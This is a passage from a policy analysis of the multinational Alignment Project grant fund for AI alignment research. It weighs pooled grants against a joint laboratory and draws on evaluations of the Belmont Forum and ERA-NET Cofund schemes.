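The coalition announced its fund in July 2025 and its grants the following February, without a treaty or a new institution. Large joint facilities can take far longer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions ITER, a fusion energy project jointly funded by rival powers. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private start-ups may overtake it. Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years. If he is roughly right, an alignment laboratory with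 delays like ITER's would open too late to matter.

This is an argument against treaties, though, and a laboratory doesn't always need one. Resolution, which is effectively a laboratory, secured its $160 million grant within six weeks of first talking to its funder. The slow part is getting several governments to agree, which a grant fund avoids by letting each keep its own rules.

A grant fund can also accept small contributions. Canada joined with C$1 million, which would cover very little of the cost of a laboratory. *Evaluation of the Belmont Forum* (Vermeer, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues, 2020) found a wide range of contributions in that partnership of mostly public funders of research on environmental change, where a funder might put between €60,000 and €4 million into one call. But a fund that is easy to join may do little to change how its members spend their money. Canada reserved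 its contribution for Canadian researchers and probably took it from an existing budget.

### What rivals could share

Grants for published research may be easier to share with a rival country than a laboratory would be. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety. They judged shared infrastructure and joint evaluations more challenging than two other kinds of work: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power went into training one, and shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents.

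They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Alignment research was not one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues assessed. The table applies their four risks to it.

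| Risk | Grants for published research | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The work makes AI more capable everywhere | Real for some methods | Real for the same methods, but members could hold results back |
| A rival catches up | Small, since everyone reads the same paper | Larger, since a rival's staff would learn unpublished techniques |
| Secrets leak | Small for proofs and work on open-weight models | Large if the laboratory holds private models |
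| A rival sabotages the work | Small for proofs, which others can check | Larger, since shared computers and code could hide a backdoor |

Grants look safer on three of the four risks. The exception is the first, because some safety methods also improve performance, and a fund that pays for open research makes those methods available to everyone. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

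The coalition has not tested any of this, because it has no Chinese member. Researchers have cooperated more than governments have. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have worked with colleagues in China more than with those in any other country since 2017. The Belmont Forum's secretariat has had staff from both the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its Chinese counterpart. Rival governments can evidently run joint calls on climate research, but they have fewer secrets to protect in that field than in AI.

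### Sixty bets, one shortlist

OpenAI argued for variety when it joined the coalition, saying that independent researchers can explore ideas that fit no company's plans. Sixty teams in eight countries are also unlikely to all make the same mistake, whereas a wrong assumption by the head of a laboratory could misdirect the whole staff. Outside researchers at Berkeley and the University of Texas did find the error in the debate theorem, but they could do so because the paper was public, not because a fund had arranged for anyone to check it.

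The 60 projects are also less independent of one another than they look, because all the applicants responded to the same agenda and the UK AI Security Institute's research sponsors chose the whole shortlist before other funders scored any applications.

A shared shortlist gives an unusual idea fewer chances of being funded. Suppose any one funder wrongly rejects a good but unfamiliar proposal half the time. If three funders ran separate calls and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would reject it only one time in eight. With one shortlist, it would be rejected half the time. Applicants save a lot of work by filling in a single form, but they lose the second and third opinions. The coalition could partly make up for this by letting each funder rescue a few rejected proposals.

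### How evaluators studied two older schemes

The Belmont Forum developed 16 joint calls between 2012 and 2019 and awarded about €154 million to 136 projects. Like the Alignment Project, it uses coordinated funding, and none of its funders has to pay for researchers abroad.

The Forum commissioned two consultancies, Technopolis and Science-Metrix, to evaluate it. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 40 people, surveyed the funders and the successful applicants, and compared papers from the projects with papers that other funders had supported. They could not survey unsuccessful applicants, because the Forum kept their details confidential.

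The European Union's ERA-NET Cofund used the mixed mode, in which the EU tops up national budgets. *Analysis of ERA-NET Cofund actions under Horizon 2020* (Gøtke, Amanatidou and colleagues, 2016), written for the European Commission, examined the scheme's first 27 networks of funders. The five experts sent one survey to about 450 partners and another to national governments, and carried out over 70 interviews. The scheme was still new, so they learned more about how it ran than about what the research achieved.

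#### Delay

Some Belmont Forum funders were finding it harder to fit their procedures to the Forum's timetable, especially research councils that had lost freedom over their spending. The European Commission cut the time it took to award a network its grant to eight months, but that covered only the funders' wait, and researchers still had to apply through the network's own call. ERA-LEARN reports that national schedules still clash in newer European partnerships, and that long approval procedures in some countries can hinder participation.

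The Alignment Project announced its grants a little over five months after its application deadline. It involved only two national governments at the start, and one institute ran the process. A coalition of 16 countries, the average for an ERA-NET Cofund call, would probably be slower.

#### Unequal national budgets

Under an earlier version of the European scheme, about 18% of the EU's contribution went unspent on average. Researchers from some countries won too few projects to use up their national budgets, while other countries could not afford all the projects their researchers had won.

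Gøtke and colleagues describe how some networks dealt with this. E-Rare-3, which funds research on rare diseases, used the results of earlier calls to predict which agencies would run short. Some of these agencies raised their budgets partway through the call, and the network funded 19 of the 21 projects that reviewers recommended. WaterWorks 2014, a network for water research, put 11% of its funding into a real common pot to fill gaps and used 94% of the money its members had committed. In some networks, the EU's top-up doubled the number of projects.

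For the Alignment Project, a reserve of 11% of £27 million would be about £3 million, enough for six or seven average grants to good applicants whose natural funder had run out of money. Governments may still refuse to contribute to such a reserve. Members of ERA-HDHL, another of the European networks, were willing to share the EU's money but agreed that they would never be asked to put national money into the real common pot.

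#### Additionality

Of the Belmont researchers who answered the survey, 67% thought their collaboration would have been unlikely to start without the Forum, and 13% thought it likely. Fewer (49%) thought they would have been unlikely to get research funding elsewhere, and 17% thought it likely.

These answers come only from winners, who have reason to speak well of their funder. Even if a collaboration would not have started without the funding, the same scientist might have done similar research with a partner closer to home.

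Publication records are better evidence, because they allow a comparison between the same researchers' work with and without the Forum's money.

| Papers by Belmont researchers | Authors in more than one country | Among the most-cited 10% in their field |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by the Forum | 73% | 40% |
| Their other papers from the same period | 59% | 25% |
| Their earlier papers | 50% | 27% |

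The Forum was paying for international research, so the first difference partly shows that grantees did what they had promised. The second difference is more impressive, but it is based on only 157 Forum papers, and the researchers may have saved their best ideas for a prestigious grant.

In the ERA-NET scheme, countries planned to contribute €2.31 for every €1 from the EU. This "leverage" does not measure how much extra funding the scheme produced, because a country may have moved its share from a national programme.

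The Alignment Project could run a better test than either evaluation did, because it rejected 41 shortlisted proposals. AISI could ask those applicants in 2027 whether they did the work anyway. If ten of them had, that would suggest that about 15 of the 60 winners would also have gone ahead without a grant, and that about £20 million of the £27 million paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. The £20 million might be an overestimate, because the winners presumably had stronger proposals and could have found other funders more easily.

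### Money, models and time

In November 2025, Irving appealed for more money, arguing that the fund was too small. Resolution's grant has since far exceeded the coalition's total.

The Alignment Project's sums look small mainly because there has been no second round, not because it pools only grants. Its one round of £27 million, or €31 million at about €1.15 to the pound, was larger than a typical European joint call. The average ERA-NET Cofund call had a planned budget of €21.6 million. European funders reach much higher totals by holding repeated calls, to which countries have committed more than €10.2 billion since 2004, according to ERA-LEARN's *Annual Report 2024*.

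The lack of access to frontier models is a more serious weakness, but a joint laboratory would also need the AI companies' permission, unless it trained frontier models itself at enormous cost. A grant programme could ask companies to run grantees' tests on their private models as a condition of membership. The laboratory's real advantage, as Resolution's founders point out, is that protecting one site is cheaper than protecting 60 university groups.

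A shared computing cluster would be a compromise. Bucknall and colleagues see it as a way to pool resources and try out verification methods on a real system. They also warn that a partner could tamper with the equipment or use it to develop something harmful.

Resolution's founders also want researchers from different areas in one organisation. The four to six months that AISI recommended for its own grants is too short to build a team, but grants can be longer. The ELLIS Institute's runs for two years, and a Belmont programme generally lasts four or five. But even with longer grants, nobody can tell Silverstein and Ganguli to stop work on their optimiser for a month and help Bergemann and Morris, whereas the director of a laboratory could. This is the one objection in the debate that a better grant programme cannot fully answer, and its importance depends on how much important work no existing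 project covers.

### Dependence on one host

AISI ran most of the Alignment Project, and when it decided against a similar programme in 2026, no other coalition member opened a second round.

Vermeer and colleagues found the same weakness in the Belmont Forum. Its secretariat had a director, two full-time fellows from the NSF, and four other people who each worked about one day a week. The NSF also paid $300,000–400,000 a year for the website and application system, and some people thought its role was too dominant. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that the staffing was unsustainable and recommended five or six full-time posts, at about €800,000 a year.

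A joint fund can change hosts, however. The Forum's secretariat moved from the French National Agency for Research in Paris to an intergovernmental institute in Montevideo in 2018. The Alignment Project could have an independent secretariat too, if its members paid for one. In Technopolis's experience, managing a complex programme often costs 12–15% of its budget, which would be £3.2–4.1 million for a £27 million fund. AISI's technical advice would be harder to replace, because few other public bodies employ a team of alignment researchers.

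### Companies' duties and absent countries

When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the coalition, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called the partnership "invaluable", but neither company announced that it would adopt methods developed through the funded research or give researchers special access to its models.

Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes a critic of the companies' role, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo. He welcomed the funding but warned against depending on foreign technology companies for AI infrastructure, because they could gain too much influence over how Britain governs its data. Microsoft and Amazon also sell cloud computing, so he has a commercial interest in the question. His objection is about who controls data, and a company could fully meet it without taking on any duty to make its models safer.

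Irving gave a better basis for the objection in 2024, when he wrote that governments have a key role in coordinating safer choices about AI. A research fund gives a government no power to do that. The best reply is that the fund was only meant to pay for knowledge, and governments can still pass laws. There is no evidence that any government has treated a company more leniently because it contributed. The coalition could also ask more of its members, such as a public response whenever a grantee finds a flaw in their methods. A company that disliked the terms might leave, and if OpenAI left, the fund would lose a fifth of its money.

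A joint laboratory would not solve this problem either. Its members would have to contribute money and perhaps staff, but they could still train their own models however they liked.

Countries outside the coalition have no representative among its funders. Two-thirds of the Belmont Forum's members thought its geographical spread was too narrow. Vermeer and colleagues attributed poorer countries' low participation largely to the funding model, under which researchers usually need a funder from their own country. Sweden's aid agency helped by supporting participants from low- and middle-income countries in a call for ocean research.

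The Alignment Project is less restrictive, because the British government's money has no nationality rule. A government that stays out therefore gives up little except a say in the fund's research priorities.

### What the coalition shared

The table sets out the division between the coalition and its members.

| | What the funders shared | What each funder kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | One announced total, over £27m | Control of its own money, at least in Canada's case, and its own contract terms |
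| Selection | One portal, AISI's shortlist and an assessment panel | The right to score full proposals by its own criteria |
| Agenda | One list of research priorities, written by AISI | Its other research programmes |
| Staff | Advice from AISI's research sponsors | Its own researchers, while grantees stayed with their own employers |
| Compute | Up to £5m in AWS credits | Its own data centres |
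| Models | No announced access beyond what customers can buy | The weights, checkpoints and training data of its private models |
| Results | Whatever grantees publish | Its own terms on publication; DSIT also has a licence to use and release the results it pays for |

The project could change most of the features in these rows and still be a grant programme rather than a laboratory, because the researchers would still work for other organisations and choose their own next steps. The funders could put all their cash into a common pot, hold a call every year, pay for five-year projects and require open publication. Companies could run grantees' tests on unreleased models.

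A shared computing cluster would bring the coalition closer to being a joint laboratory. If grantees only booked time on the machines, as astronomers do on a telescope, the coalition would still be a grant programme, with a facility attached. It would become a joint laboratory once the members together employed researchers to work there and appointed a director who could move them between problems.

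That step requires a legal body that can hire people and sign contracts. The Belmont Forum is not one, so its director is employed by the institute in Montevideo. Vermeer and colleagues thought that giving the Forum legal status would probably need approval from every member at the highest level, in some cases from a national cabinet.

Other governments could create a joint laboratory more quickly by sending money and staff to AISI, which already employs an alignment team, and taking seats on a board that directs the work. This would not require a treaty, but the coalition would depend on the British government even more than it does now.
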